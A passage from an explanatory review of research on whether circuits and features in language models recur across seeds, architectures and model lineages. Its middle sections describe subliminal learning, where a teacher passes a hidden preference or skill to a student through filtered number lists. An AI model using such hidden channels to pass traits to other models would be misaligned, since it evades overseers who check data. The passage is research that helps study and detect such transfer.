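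In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) found a similar mixture in four seeds of a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters. They mapped how strongly each head's weights affected the prediction of each kind of token, such as word endings, numbers or repeated phrases. The maps had much the same layout in all four models and developed similarly, but differed in some details.

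### Better predictions without closer agreement

A model's predictions can improve without becoming more like those of its siblings. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five seeds at each of five Pythia sizes. They measured the difference between two models' predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

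Σ *p*(*s*) log(*p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)),

where *p*(*s*) and *q*(*s*) are the probabilities that the models give to token *s* as the next one, and the sum covers all tokens. It is zero only if the two models make identical predictions.

The seeds went through four phases:

1. Until about step 16, all of the models gave nearly equal probability to every token, so they differed little.
2. From step 16 to 256 they became much more alike, as they learned how common each token is.
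3. From step 256 to 2,000 they moved apart, as they began to use the context, each in a different way.
4. After step 2,000 the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest did not.

Prediction error fell throughout, even while the models were moving apart. The last phase began at about the time induction heads form, so the heads may help stabilize training, but Fehlauer and colleagues did not test this by preventing the heads from forming. At the end of training, the models agreed well on frequent tokens and on words such as "the" and "of", but they disagreed more on rare tokens than they had before training.

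These measurements cover only outputs, so they don't show whether the mechanisms differ. They are relevant to the theorems that assume two models make the same predictions, because the smallest Pythia models did not make the same predictions even with the same data and architecture.

### One lookup task, several designs

A new lineage would differ from today's models in much more than its random seed. Arora and colleagues went further by training seven architectures on *associative recall*, a lookup task with no natural language. The model reads a series of key-value pairs, then one of the keys again, and must give the matching value. For example, after "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the answer is 3.

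With 32 pairs to remember, the transformer gave the right answer a probability of essentially 100%. Based, a design that alternates short convolutions with a simplified form of attention, reached 98.9%, and Mamba reached 90.3%. Two other state space models, H3 and Hyena, largely failed.

To see how the models found the answer, Arora and colleagues replaced the first C, the key that goes with 3, so that the model could no longer look it up. They then restored the original internal activity at one position in the second layer's input and checked whether the right answer returned. If restoring the activity at the 3 brings the answer back, the first layer had stored the key alongside its value, as in the induction circuit. If only restoring the activity at the final C does so, the first layer had already done the whole lookup.

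In the transformer and Based, restoring the value's position recovered the answer almost completely. In the largest Mamba model, restoring that position left the answer at 5.4%, while restoring the final key's position returned it to 90.3%, so Mamba had apparently done everything in one layer.

Within that layer, however, Mamba has a short convolution that blends neighboring tokens, and it could not learn the task without this convolution or with one that covered only a single token. In most Mamba models that learned the task, the convolution moved information about the key to the position of the *next* key, and the state space component retrieved it from there. Arora and colleagues count this as induction because the model associates a key with its value and then retrieves the value in a separate step.

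Arora and colleagues also designed a harder task, Associative Treecall, in which a grammar generates the text and related tokens need not be adjacent. Mamba matched or beat every other architecture on this task at each size, so comparing scores would not have revealed that it usually works differently from a transformer. When they removed its convolutions, Mamba still scored 93.4%, but it switched to storing the key at the value and looking it up in the next layer, as a transformer does. The same design can therefore reach either solution, depending on a small component and on the task.

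### From matching features to matching uses

In 2024, Wang and colleagues published the first detailed comparison of Transformer and Mamba features. They used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. A feature might be active only on digits or on one kind of phrase. For each feature in a Pythia transformer, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with it over a million tokens.

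The average correlation between Mamba and Pythia features was 0.74. It was 0.76 between two Pythia models with different seeds, and 0.81 between two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. But the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, and more complex features matched less well. Wang and colleagues also found that their Mamba model, trained on ordinary text, stored a token's information one position late, much as Arora and colleagues' models did.

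Later studies differ on how much such matches mean. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (Oruganti, 2026) again found that the vast majority of features were nearly identical in Pythia and Mamba, though in one case study Mamba used a single feature for unrelated formatting oddities that Pythia represented separately. Features can also look alike without doing the same job, as with the LSTM's Fourier spikes. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.78 between the activity of a Mamba model and a transformer, but only 0.23 between their functions, and only 5% of features could transfer from one to the other.

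Some of the mismatch comes from the autoencoders used to find features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders repeatedly on the same models and found that many features changed with the autoencoder's seed. These unstable features contributed little individually and often divided the same small region of activity in different ways. A comparison that matches features one by one can therefore miss something that two models share. Barez and colleagues treat it as an open question whether findings about transformers reflect general properties of neural computation.

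### Two ways to add on a clock

Training can produce different algorithms even on a tiny task with one correct answer for every input. *Modular addition* is addition on a clock face, so on a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found two main algorithms in small networks trained on this task.

Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. To compute 8 + 6, the *Clock* algorithm adds these angles, which requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points. The sum is 420 degrees, which is 60 degrees past a full turn, or 2 o'clock.

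The *Pizza* algorithm takes the point halfway between the two, which lies in the direction of 210 degrees, and then doubles that angle, which also gives 420. It has a weakness that the Clock does not. The points for 9 and 3 are opposite each other, so the halfway point is the center of the circle and has no direction. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out, the Pizza's score for a possible answer *c* to *a* + *b* is

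|cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

where *k* is the angle between neighboring numbers. The Clock's score lacks the first factor, which is zero for opposite points. A network can get around this by using several circles on which the numbers are in different orders, so that two numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues kept the task the same and varied the network's width and the strength of its attention. They found sharp switches between the two algorithms. Networks often ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and some used solutions without circles.

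Two later works argue that the networks are more alike than this suggests. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both algorithms are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. In one network that adds modulo 59, a group of neurons responds to roughly every fourth number. By itself, this group can only narrow the answer to evenly spaced candidates. Groups with other spacings have different candidates, and the correct answer is the one they share. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that the two kinds of network tend to produce outputs with the same overall shape, and differ at intermediate stages because of how the first layer aligns the two inputs.

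These accounts can all be correct, but the broader description leaves out the Pizza algorithm's weakness with opposite numbers, which matters for predicting where the network might fail.

### From these experiments to new lineages

Fu and colleagues found that the transformer, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 all separated the remainders, but the plain LSTM did not. Had they stopped after the first three, the rule of succession would have given a 4/5 chance that the next architecture would succeed too. The three were less independent than they appeared because they all had residual connections, and this became clear only when the LSTM was tested. An untried architecture may lack some other component that every model so far has had and that nobody has thought to remove.

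Changing one ingredient at a time also leaves most combinations untested. Muon affected Mamba-2 and the transformer differently, which shows that the effect of changing one ingredient can depend on the others. A new lineage might differ from today's models in data, architecture and objective at once.

Another difficulty is that most of these models are thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. Fu and colleagues' 300-million-parameter models separated the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 but were near chance for 3, 7 and 9. When the researchers probed eight released models, the results for 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect in all of them, as the small models suggested they would be. But DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, also scored 84% for 7 and 92% for 9. Its training data differ too, so size may not be the only reason.

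The seed studies suggest opposite trends. In Bali and colleagues' experiments, heads in the middle layers differed more between runs as models got deeper, whereas Fehlauer and colleagues found that predictions became more similar between runs as models got larger. If both trends continue, two separately trained frontier models could give very similar answers but distribute computation quite differently among their attention heads. Neither study included a model with more than 410 million parameters.

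## Experiments in which one model inherits from another

In these experiments, researchers deliberately pass something from one model to another and measure what the second model acquires. The retraining experiments instead kept the models apart so that copied weights could not explain a match. Some researchers train a student model on text that a teacher model wrote, to find out how closely related the two must be for the transfer to work. Others continue training a finished model with a different objective, which shows what happens to its inherited mechanisms.

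### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues first described *subliminal learning* in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue short lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt lists 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and the teacher continues with 654, 823, 571 and so on. The researchers discarded any answer that contained more than numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student started from the same base model as the teacher but never got the instruction about owls. After fine-tuning, it often named the owl as its favorite animal.

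In the original experiments, this transfer largely required a shared base model. For example, *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that numbers from a GPT-4.1 teacher did not give a Qwen student the preference. The effect therefore looked like a clear case of common descent. The preference reached the student through the teacher's text, but apparently only because the two models already had nearly the same weights.

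Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why shared weights help. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate its core, which goes as follows:

1. Teacher and student start from the same weights. Training gives the teacher some trait and moves its weights by Δ.
2. This move also changes the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs, such as lists of numbers. If the move is small, the outputs change by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how much each output responds to each weight.
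3. The student learns to match those outputs. Its first step of gradient descent is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ.
4. To see whether this step points the same way as the teacher's move, we take the inner product of the two. It is proportional to |*J*Δ|², which is positive whenever the teacher's unrelated outputs changed at all.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and its output on number prompts is the first weight plus twice the second. If the teacher's weights moved by (3, 1), that output rose by 5, and the student's first training step is proportional to (5, 10). Both of the student's weights increase, as the teacher's did, but in different proportions. If the preference for owls increases with the first weight, the student gains some of it without training on anything about owls.

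The theorem covers only the first step, because later steps start from weights that the teacher never had. It also doesn't apply to a student that starts from different weights. Such a student has a different *J*, and since the order of hidden units is arbitrary, the weight in a given position may have a different function. The theorem doesn't rule out transfer between different models, but *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that such transfer can't happen. It treats the teacher as essentially a random network that turns a bias into a shift in the numbers, so only a student with the same network could recover the bias from them.

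*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested what happens after the first training step. It used a small network with one output for each of the ten handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The two sets of outputs share their hidden layers, an arrangement that *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyzes mathematically. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher, saw only images of random noise, and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs. Over 100 runs, the student classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

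On 78% of training steps, the student's update also slightly improved its digit classification. The average cosine between the update and the direction that improved classification was only 0.0075, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that improved classification, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. This small but persistent alignment therefore accounted for the transfer.

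Shared starting weights are not always enough for a student to inherit its teacher's behavior. Zhang and Chen trained networks on both digits and pictures of clothing, then taught a teacher network to confuse trousers with sandals. They trained students with the same starting weights only on the teacher's outputs for digits. In a network with four hidden units, the student made the mistake about 41% as often as its teacher. In convolutional networks, the student hardly ever made it, because the outputs for digits contained almost no information about the weights that mattered for clothing.

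### What can pass between copies of one model

A preference for an animal is a simple trait that a student could acquire without gaining any new mechanism, so Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a teacher can also pass on a skill. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to count the letters in a string of words, which raised its accuracy from 27% to 95%. This teacher then answered 11,000 ordinary instructions, and the researchers filtered out anything about counting letters or spelling. A student trained on these answers counted correctly 60% of the time.

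In another experiment, a teacher model learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, an arbitrary function it could not have seen in pretraining. A student then trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next word in unrelated text. The student's predictions accounted for 38% of the variation in the function's outputs, compared with 27% for the best linear formula, so it had learned part of the function's nonlinear structure. When the student trained only on the words the teacher wrote, it did not learn the function at all.

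Blank, Bhatia and colleagues propose a mechanism for how simple preferences pass from teacher to student in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity by roughly the same vector on every input, and the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher generates. When the researchers removed this vector from the teacher as it generated the numbers, the students acquired almost no preference. The students still acquired the preference when the researchers added the vector to the teacher instead of giving it the instruction.

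This account suggests why transfer should stay within one model. Adding a "cat" vector makes a model write about cats, but it also changes the numbers the model generates, in ways that depend on how that model arranges its concepts. In another model, the same numbers need not be linked to cats. Blank and colleagues tested this with Qwen and OLMo. Adding Qwen's vector for a trait helped Qwen predict the numbers it had generated under that trait, but adding OLMo's vector made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. This supports their explanation, but it doesn't show that transfer between the two models fails, because they did not train a student of one on numbers from the other.

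A single vector can't explain everything that passes from one model to another. Dubiński and colleagues searched for the vector that best produced the random network's function. On ordinary test inputs, the vector did as well as the student. On inputs halfway between the whole numbers used in training, the vector accounted for 11% of the variation and the student for 29%.

### Separating what the models share

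Two copies of "the same model" share their initial random weights, pretraining data, data order, size and architecture. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separated these factors in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small Pythia and OLMo models without any chat training. They fine-tuned each teacher to prefer an animal, had it generate numbers, and trained students on the numbers. Control students learned from numbers generated by the untuned base models. They measured preference as the probability that a student assigns to the animal's name as the next word after a suitable prompt.

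Tang and colleagues counted *exceedances*, which are students of a biased teacher that give the animal a higher probability than every control student does. Few students would do this by chance, so a large number of exceedances shows that transfer happens in some runs, even if a typical student barely changes. To find out how many to expect by chance, they randomly reshuffled the results 20,000 times. The chance limit in the table is the number that only 5% of reshuffles exceeded.

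| Teacher and student | Share of students that are exceedances | Exceedances | Chance limit | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia, 160 million parameters** | | | | | |
| Same model | 97% | 5,806 | 258 | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 5,730 | 383 | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 957 | 264 | 1.9 | 29.2 |
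| Both different | 19% | 5,010 | 586 | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo, 1 billion parameters** | | | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 907 | 62 | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Same initial weights, different corpus | 37% | 785 | 101 | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Different initial weights, same corpus | 48% | 501 | 61 | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Both different | 37% | 767 | 101 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Across sizes and architectures** | | | | | |
| Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M | 18% | 1,703 | 401 | 1.9 | 44.8 |
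| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 774 | 229 | 2.5 | 18.9 |

The gains are percentage-point increases in probability over a matched control. They cover only the exceedances, so they overstate the average student's gain.

Transfer still occurred when the models did not share these ingredients, so none of them is necessary, but it was usually far weaker than between identical models. In Pythia, the median gain fell from 35.3 points to 0.8 when the models shared neither initial weights nor data order. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models tended to come from long training that made the students worse at ordinary text, which was hardly a problem in OLMo.

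The two families disagree about which ingredient matters more. Sharing initial weights helped much more than sharing data order in Pythia. In OLMo, models that shared only their initial weights did no better than models that shared neither ingredient, and a shared corpus helped somewhat. (The comparison also required some detective work. Tang and colleagues discovered that released Pythia models meant to differ in their initial weights had the same ones, so they had to retrain models with different weights themselves.)

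None of this contradicts the theorem, which assumes that teacher and student have the same weights just before fine-tuning. Only identical base models meet that condition. Two models that begin pretraining with the same random weights but are trained on the data in a different order have different weights by the end of pretraining. The theorem therefore covers only the two "same model" rows of the table, which have the strongest transfer.

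The likelihood ratio measures how strongly transfer indicates shared ancestry. In Pythia, an exceedance is about five times as probable between copies of one model as between models with different initial weights and data order (97% against 19%). In OLMo, the ratio is only 2.3. A large gain is much better evidence than an exceedance alone. Half of the exceedances between copies of a Pythia model were above 35 points, while 95% of those between models with different initial weights and data order were at or below 9.4 points.

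In Pythia, numbers may influence an unrelated model partly because the signal they carry is crude. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training data with one drawn at random, matching only how often the biased teacher began an answer with each number. Pythia students built from the same model as their teacher still acquired 40–92% of the usual preference, and OLMo students acquired 5–36%. Earlier studies of larger chat models had found that shuffling the numbers across answers removed most of the effect, so those models probably rely more on the order of the numbers. Another model may respond more readily to simple frequencies than to a pattern in the order, but Tang and colleagues ran this test only within single models.

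In another version of the experiment, the student continued ordinary passages and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of from text the teacher had written. A preference for bears passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including pairings of Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. In 13 of the 30, the student acquired a stronger preference than it did from a teacher built on its own base model.

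However, these probabilities include the probability of the word "bear". Tang and colleagues ran a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens and removed animal names from the comparison. Almost none of the preference then passed from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one, though some still passed between identical models. The strong transfer between different models therefore seems to have come mostly from the animal names, and transfer through those names doesn't require any hidden similarity between the models.

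### Why the studies disagree

Other attempts at transfer between different base models have been less successful. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on text from their letter-counting Qwen teacher, it scored 9.5% on letter counting, compared with 9.3% for a control. Nemotron can learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

Feng and colleagues trained a Llama student and a Qwen student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that favored cats. The training had a small effect on the Llama student, which named the cat in a few percent of its answers, up from 0 in 1,000 before. The Qwen student named it in 57–80% of its answers. Each setting had only one run, but a smaller version of the experiment with two runs per student showed the same gap.

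These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies set different thresholds for success. Tang and colleagues looked for small changes in probability over thousands of runs, and a gain of two points counts as an exceedance if no control reached it. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether one student could perform a skill, and a weak transfer might not be enough for that. If the Nemotron student had inherited as little of the teacher's trait as the Llama student did, its score might well have looked the same as the control's.

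Training choices also matter a great deal. Many researchers fine-tune with *LoRA*, which freezes the original weights and learns a correction to each weight matrix. The *rank* of the correction is the number of independent directions in which it can change the matrix. Feng and colleagues found that, after training on 25,800 examples, a Qwen student with a rank-1 correction named the cat 87% of the time, while one whose weights could all change did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 examples, both kinds of student acquired a strong preference for the cat. A failed transfer at one setting is therefore weak evidence that transfer would fail at every setting.

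Failing to detect an inherited trait under one set of test conditions is weak evidence that the student didn't inherit it. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), subliminal learning weakens or disappears when the student's standing instructions, such as "You are a helpful assistant", differ between training and testing. Feng and colleagues report that many of their students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favorite animal, but still mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions.

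Relatedness probably explains some of the difference as well. Pythia and OLMo have similar tokenizers, so they divide a list of numbers in much the same way. Qwen and Llama come from different companies and differ in many respects. No study has varied these factors one at a time for large models.

Traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose, but the prose may be more related to the trait than it seems. Feng and colleagues examined a published data set meant to pass on a preference for Catholicism without mentioning it. About one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When they regenerated the data and filtered them with a different model, students named Catholicism about half as often. Any model that has learned English could pick up such hints, so this kind of transfer is weak evidence of shared ancestry.

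### Transfer is indirect evidence of shared mechanisms

All of these experiments measure how readily a trait passes between models, but none compares the circuits of teacher and student. If two models pass a preference easily, they must connect numbers with animals in a partly similar way, but the similarity could be limited to a few incidental associations in otherwise different networks. Weak transfer also does not mean that two models share few mechanisms. Qwen and Llama models both have induction heads, though a preference for cats hardly passed from one to the other.

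Transfer also isn't symmetric, as any measure of similarity should be. If model A shares a mechanism with model B, then B shares it with A, but Tang and colleagues found that swapping teacher and student can change the amount of transfer considerably. For example, when the students learned from probabilities, the smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them.

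One possible explanation is that passing on a preference and acquiring one are separate abilities. Tang and colleagues saw the two develop separately when they paired 13 stages in the pretraining of the same Pythia model as teachers and students. The stage at 85,000 steps, for instance, was a better teacher than student. To predict how much of a preference would transfer, they multiplied a factor for the teacher's stage by one for the student's and corrected for how close together the two stages were. This accounted for 95–98% of the variation. Transfer between these stages depended heavily on how well one taught and the other learned, and only partly on how similar they were.

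The experiments support a distinction between levels of similarity. The details that let a preference pass strongly through meaningless numbers are mostly peculiar to one set of weights, as we would expect of a match in configuration, so a new lineage would probably not share them. The weak transfer between separately trained models suggests that some of these associations also arise independently or come from overlapping training text. We can't tell which from these experiments, because every model in them learned from large collections of human writing.

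### Inherited weights with a new objective

A student in these experiments receives a trait but keeps doing the same kind of task. Converting a model to a different way of generating text is a harder test of inheritance. Most language models are *autoregressive*, meaning they write from left to right and predict each token from the ones before it. A *masked diffusion model* starts with text in which a mask token replaces some or all of the words, and over several rounds it predicts the missing words from the visible text on both sides.

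Training a diffusion model from random weights is expensive, so some developers start with the weights of a trained autoregressive model and continue training with the diffusion objective. The new model inherits all of its ancestor's circuits, but the change of objective changes the selection pressure on them. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-7B with its descendant Dream, and LLaMA-2-7B with its descendant DiffuLLaMA.

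They used four tasks. In two of them, the text before the answer is enough to determine it:

- *Name tracking.* In a story where Ana and Luis go out and Luis gives someone a ring, the model has to work out that Ana receives it.
- *Later year.* The model completes a date range with a year later than the first.

The other two tasks require the model to take account of the whole sequence:

- *Gap filling.* The model supplies a missing phrase that fits the text on both sides.
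- *Countdown.* The model combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target.

For each task, Kong and colleagues changed the input so that the right answer changed, and estimated how much each of the model's connections contributed to the difference in output. They kept the 1,000 most important connections in each model and compared the two sets. They also calculated the average layer of the important components. The numbers of shared connections below are calculated from the overlap ratios they report.

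| Task | Pair | Shared connections (of 1,000) | Average layer, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name tracking | Qwen, Dream | 324 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 95.6% → 90.2% |
| | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 162 | 18.2 → 19.8 | 97.2% → 87.6% |
| Later year | Qwen, Dream | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 96.2% → 91.8% |
| | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 102 | 17.3 → 11.7 | 94.3% → 83.2% |
| Gap filling | Qwen, Dream | 367 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 63.2% → 75.3% |
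| | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 | 64.0% → 69.5% |
| Countdown | Qwen, Dream | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 23.6% → 47.7% |
| | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 62 | 17.1 → 5.3 | 25.3% → 32.2% |

Dream kept a substantial part of Qwen's organization for tracking names. About a third of the important connections in Qwen were still important in Dream, and name tracking stayed in the later layers. Removing the shared connections cut accuracy to 28%, whereas removing the same number of unshared connections left it at 92%.

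After training, only 16 of the 1,000 connections that were important for Countdown in Qwen remained important in Dream, and the computation moved almost 12 layers earlier. Removing the new early structures hurt performance more than removing random or later ones. Accuracy doubled in Dream, so the new arrangement was better suited to the task.

Kong and colleagues conclude that training keeps inherited circuits where they remain compatible with the task and reorganizes them where the task requires coordinating the whole text. The shift toward early layers fits this conclusion well, since it is large for gap filling and Countdown in both pairs. But the processing for completing a date also moved four to six layers earlier, although that task doesn't require seeing the text that follows. The shared connections fit the conclusion less well, because Dream kept more of them for gap filling than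 for name tracking, and DiffuLLaMA kept few for any task except name tracking.

Individual components changed even where the connections persisted. In the autoregressive models, a few components strongly favored particular names, while in Dream and DiffuLLaMA this preference was weaker and spread over more components. A monitor based on one of the old components might therefore miss what it used to detect, even though the model could still track names.

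The comparison covers only problems that both models in a pair solved, about 20% of the Countdown problems. It therefore leaves out problems that Dream solved but Qwen did not, where we might expect the largest changes. Conversion changed the training data as well as the objective. To separate their effects, researchers could train another copy of Qwen on Dream's new data with the old objective and see how many of its circuits change.

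### Induction without an autoregressive ancestor

None of Kong and colleagues' tasks isolates the induction circuit. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) studied this circuit in masked diffusion models, but they trained their models from random weights instead of converting finished ones. Any induction circuit in these models must therefore have formed under the masked diffusion objective.

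The experiment compared small autoregressive and diffusion transformers with one, two or three layers, trained on the same data and otherwise identical in design. The test for induction repeated a sequence of random tokens and measured how much one copy helped the model predict a missing token in the other. The diffusion models learned induction and, like the autoregressive models, needed at least two layers to do so. In the two-layer models, the repetition multiplied the probability of the right token by about 62 on average. It helped nearly as much when the complete copy came after the missing token, which an autoregressive model can't use.

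The circuit resembles the familiar one, but has to solve an additional problem. Suppose a text contains "Ines Okafor smiled" and, elsewhere, "Ines", a blank and "smiled". An ordinary induction head makes its query from the visible current token, but here the current token is a mask, which looks the same everywhere. The diffusion models get around this as follows:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head adds "preceded by Ines" at the blank and also at "Okafor". A next-token head adds "followed by smiled" at both positions.
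2. In the second layer, some induction heads at the blank look for another position with the same previous token, and others for one with the same next token. Both kinds find "Okafor".
3. They copy it, which raises the model's score for "Okafor" at the blank.

The early heads thus supply both the query and the key, whereas in the standard circuit they supply mainly the key. Catruna and Radoi confirmed that the two routes work separately. They gave the models a blank whose left neighbor pointed to one answer and whose right neighbor pointed to another, and the models assigned the two answers about equal probability. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction toward the right neighbor's answer, and removing the next-token head shifted it toward the left neighbor's. The same organization appeared in all six models they analyzed, though in different heads.

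The diffusion models' advantage came from using the neighbors on both sides of the blank. When they could see only those to the left, repetition multiplied the probability of the right token by about 9, compared with 32 in the autoregressive model.

This is good evidence that the pressure to copy from context produces induction under more than one objective, since none of the models inherited weights from another. It is weaker evidence about lineages that differ in other ways, because all the models shared a corpus, a tokenizer and nearly all their architecture. They were also very small and had only attention layers.

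### When the pressure changes

A change of objective doesn't affect all inherited mechanisms equally. In the earlier model of descent, *r* is the rate at which a lineage redraws a trait. Converting Qwen to Dream came close to redrawing the Countdown mechanism but left much of the name-tracking mechanism in place, so *r* differs between mechanisms even within a single model. It seems to be lowest where the old method still gives the right answer.

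It is harder to tell whether the new training maintained the name-tracking circuit or merely left it undisturbed. Training a model from random weights on the diffusion objective would help to settle this, because that model would inherit nothing. If it formed a similar circuit, that would indicate that the new objective favors the circuit. If it used another method, the circuit in Dream would more likely be left over from earlier training.

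Catruna and Radoi have provided that half of the comparison for induction, and the new objective does favor a version of the circuit. The other half is missing, since neither study shows whether Dream and DiffuLLaMA still use their ancestors' induction heads, have adapted them to attend in both directions, or have formed new ones alongside them.

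## Family relations and shared errors among released models

Unlike with models they train themselves, researchers often don't know what released models have in common, because many developers disclose little about their training data and some don't document which model they started from. A survey that found the same circuit in 300 released models would therefore be hard to interpret, since many of them could descend from a few base models, such as Llama and Qwen, or have learned from the same web text or teacher model.

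Anthropologists call this difficulty *Galton's problem*. In 1888 Edward Tylor presented to the Anthropological Institute a comparison of marriage customs in some 350 societies. He had found that certain customs occurred together more often than chance would explain, and he inferred that one led to the other. For example, a husband and his wife's parents formally avoided each other especially often in societies where couples lived with the wife's family. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how many of the societies had developed their customs independently. If some had copied a pair of customs from their neighbors or inherited it from shared ancestors, Tylor had counted one event several times.

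Biologists face the same problem. In 1985 Joseph Felsenstein described an extreme case with 40 species, 20 from each of two groups. Two traits can correlate strongly across all 40 species even if they changed together only once, when the groups separated. Biologists now often compare the differences between neighboring branches of a family tree, and anthropologists often study only one society from each cultural region. Both methods require knowing how the cases are related, as does calculating an effective sample size for AI models.

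### Family trees from model outputs

Comparing weights, as Zhu and colleagues did, is a reliable way to detect copying, but companies such as OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading models private. To include these models, researchers have to infer relatedness from behavior. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method that geneticists use to compare populations. A geneticist records how common each variant of a gene is in each population. Yax and colleagues treat a prompt as a gene, and the possible next tokens as its variants. If *P*₁(*a*|*g*) is the share of the time that model 1 continues prompt *g* with token *a*, the similarity of two models is

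*S* = Σ *P*₁(*a*|*g*) *P*₂(*a*|*g*) / √(Σ *P*₁(*a*|*g*)² × Σ *P*₂(*a*|*g*)²),

where each sum covers all prompts and tokens. The distance between the models is −log *S*.

Suppose three models are compared on a single prompt. Model A continues it with "the" 80% of the time and "a" 20% of the time, model B 60% and 40%, and model C 10% and 90%. A and B have a similarity of 0.94 and a distance of 0.06, while A and C have a similarity of 0.35 and a distance of 1.06. In practice, 128 prompts with 32 samples each gave a good balance between precision and the amount of sampling required. When two models had different tokenizers, Yax and colleagues compared the first four characters of the continuations instead of the first token.

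A standard algorithm called neighbor joining then turns the distances into a tree. Yax and colleagues tested this on nine models from the Mistral family whose developers had disclosed their ancestry. From the way the models continued mathematical text, the method correctly recovered the family tree of the five that had no descendants in the set. With programming prompts, it again got the branching right but misplaced the root. It is thus easier to infer which models are related than which came first. The algorithm also assumes that all ancestors are extinct, so it places every model at the tip of a branch, including Mistral 7B, which is still in use but belongs at a fork because other models descend from it.

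Yax and colleagues compared 111 open and 45 closed models. The Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models mostly formed clusters of their own. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were mixed together, although different organizations had trained them. Each had learned from its own version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared whole answers instead of the first few letters. They gave 305 models from 153 organizations the same 600 prompts and used a separate model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each model, they joined these lists and multiplied the result by a random matrix to compress it to 128 numbers, which they call the model's DNA. This compression roughly preserves the distances between models.

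The test used 83 pairs of models that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, lists as related, and 83 random pairs assumed to be unrelated. A classifier trained on 80% of these pairs judged 92–93% of the rest correctly. With PhyloLM's distances, the figure was 74%. Guessing that two models are related whenever the same organization released them was right 59% of the time.

The method also suggested relations that Hugging Face doesn't list. The developers of Vicuna and Orca 2 had said that they fine-tuned Llama, but not which versions. Wu and colleagues found Vicuna among the Llama base models and Orca 2 among the Llama chat models, so their parents are probably in those groups. They also argue that many of the classifier's apparent false alarms are real relations that Hugging Face's records omit. The argument is convincing for nine of the 15 examples they list, which pair two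 of Alibaba's own Qwen models. At least three other examples link models with no obvious common origin: one pairs Falcon-7B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and two pair a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with Llama 3 and with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. These models may share a source, such as training text, or the classifier may have been wrong.

### When convergence looks like descent

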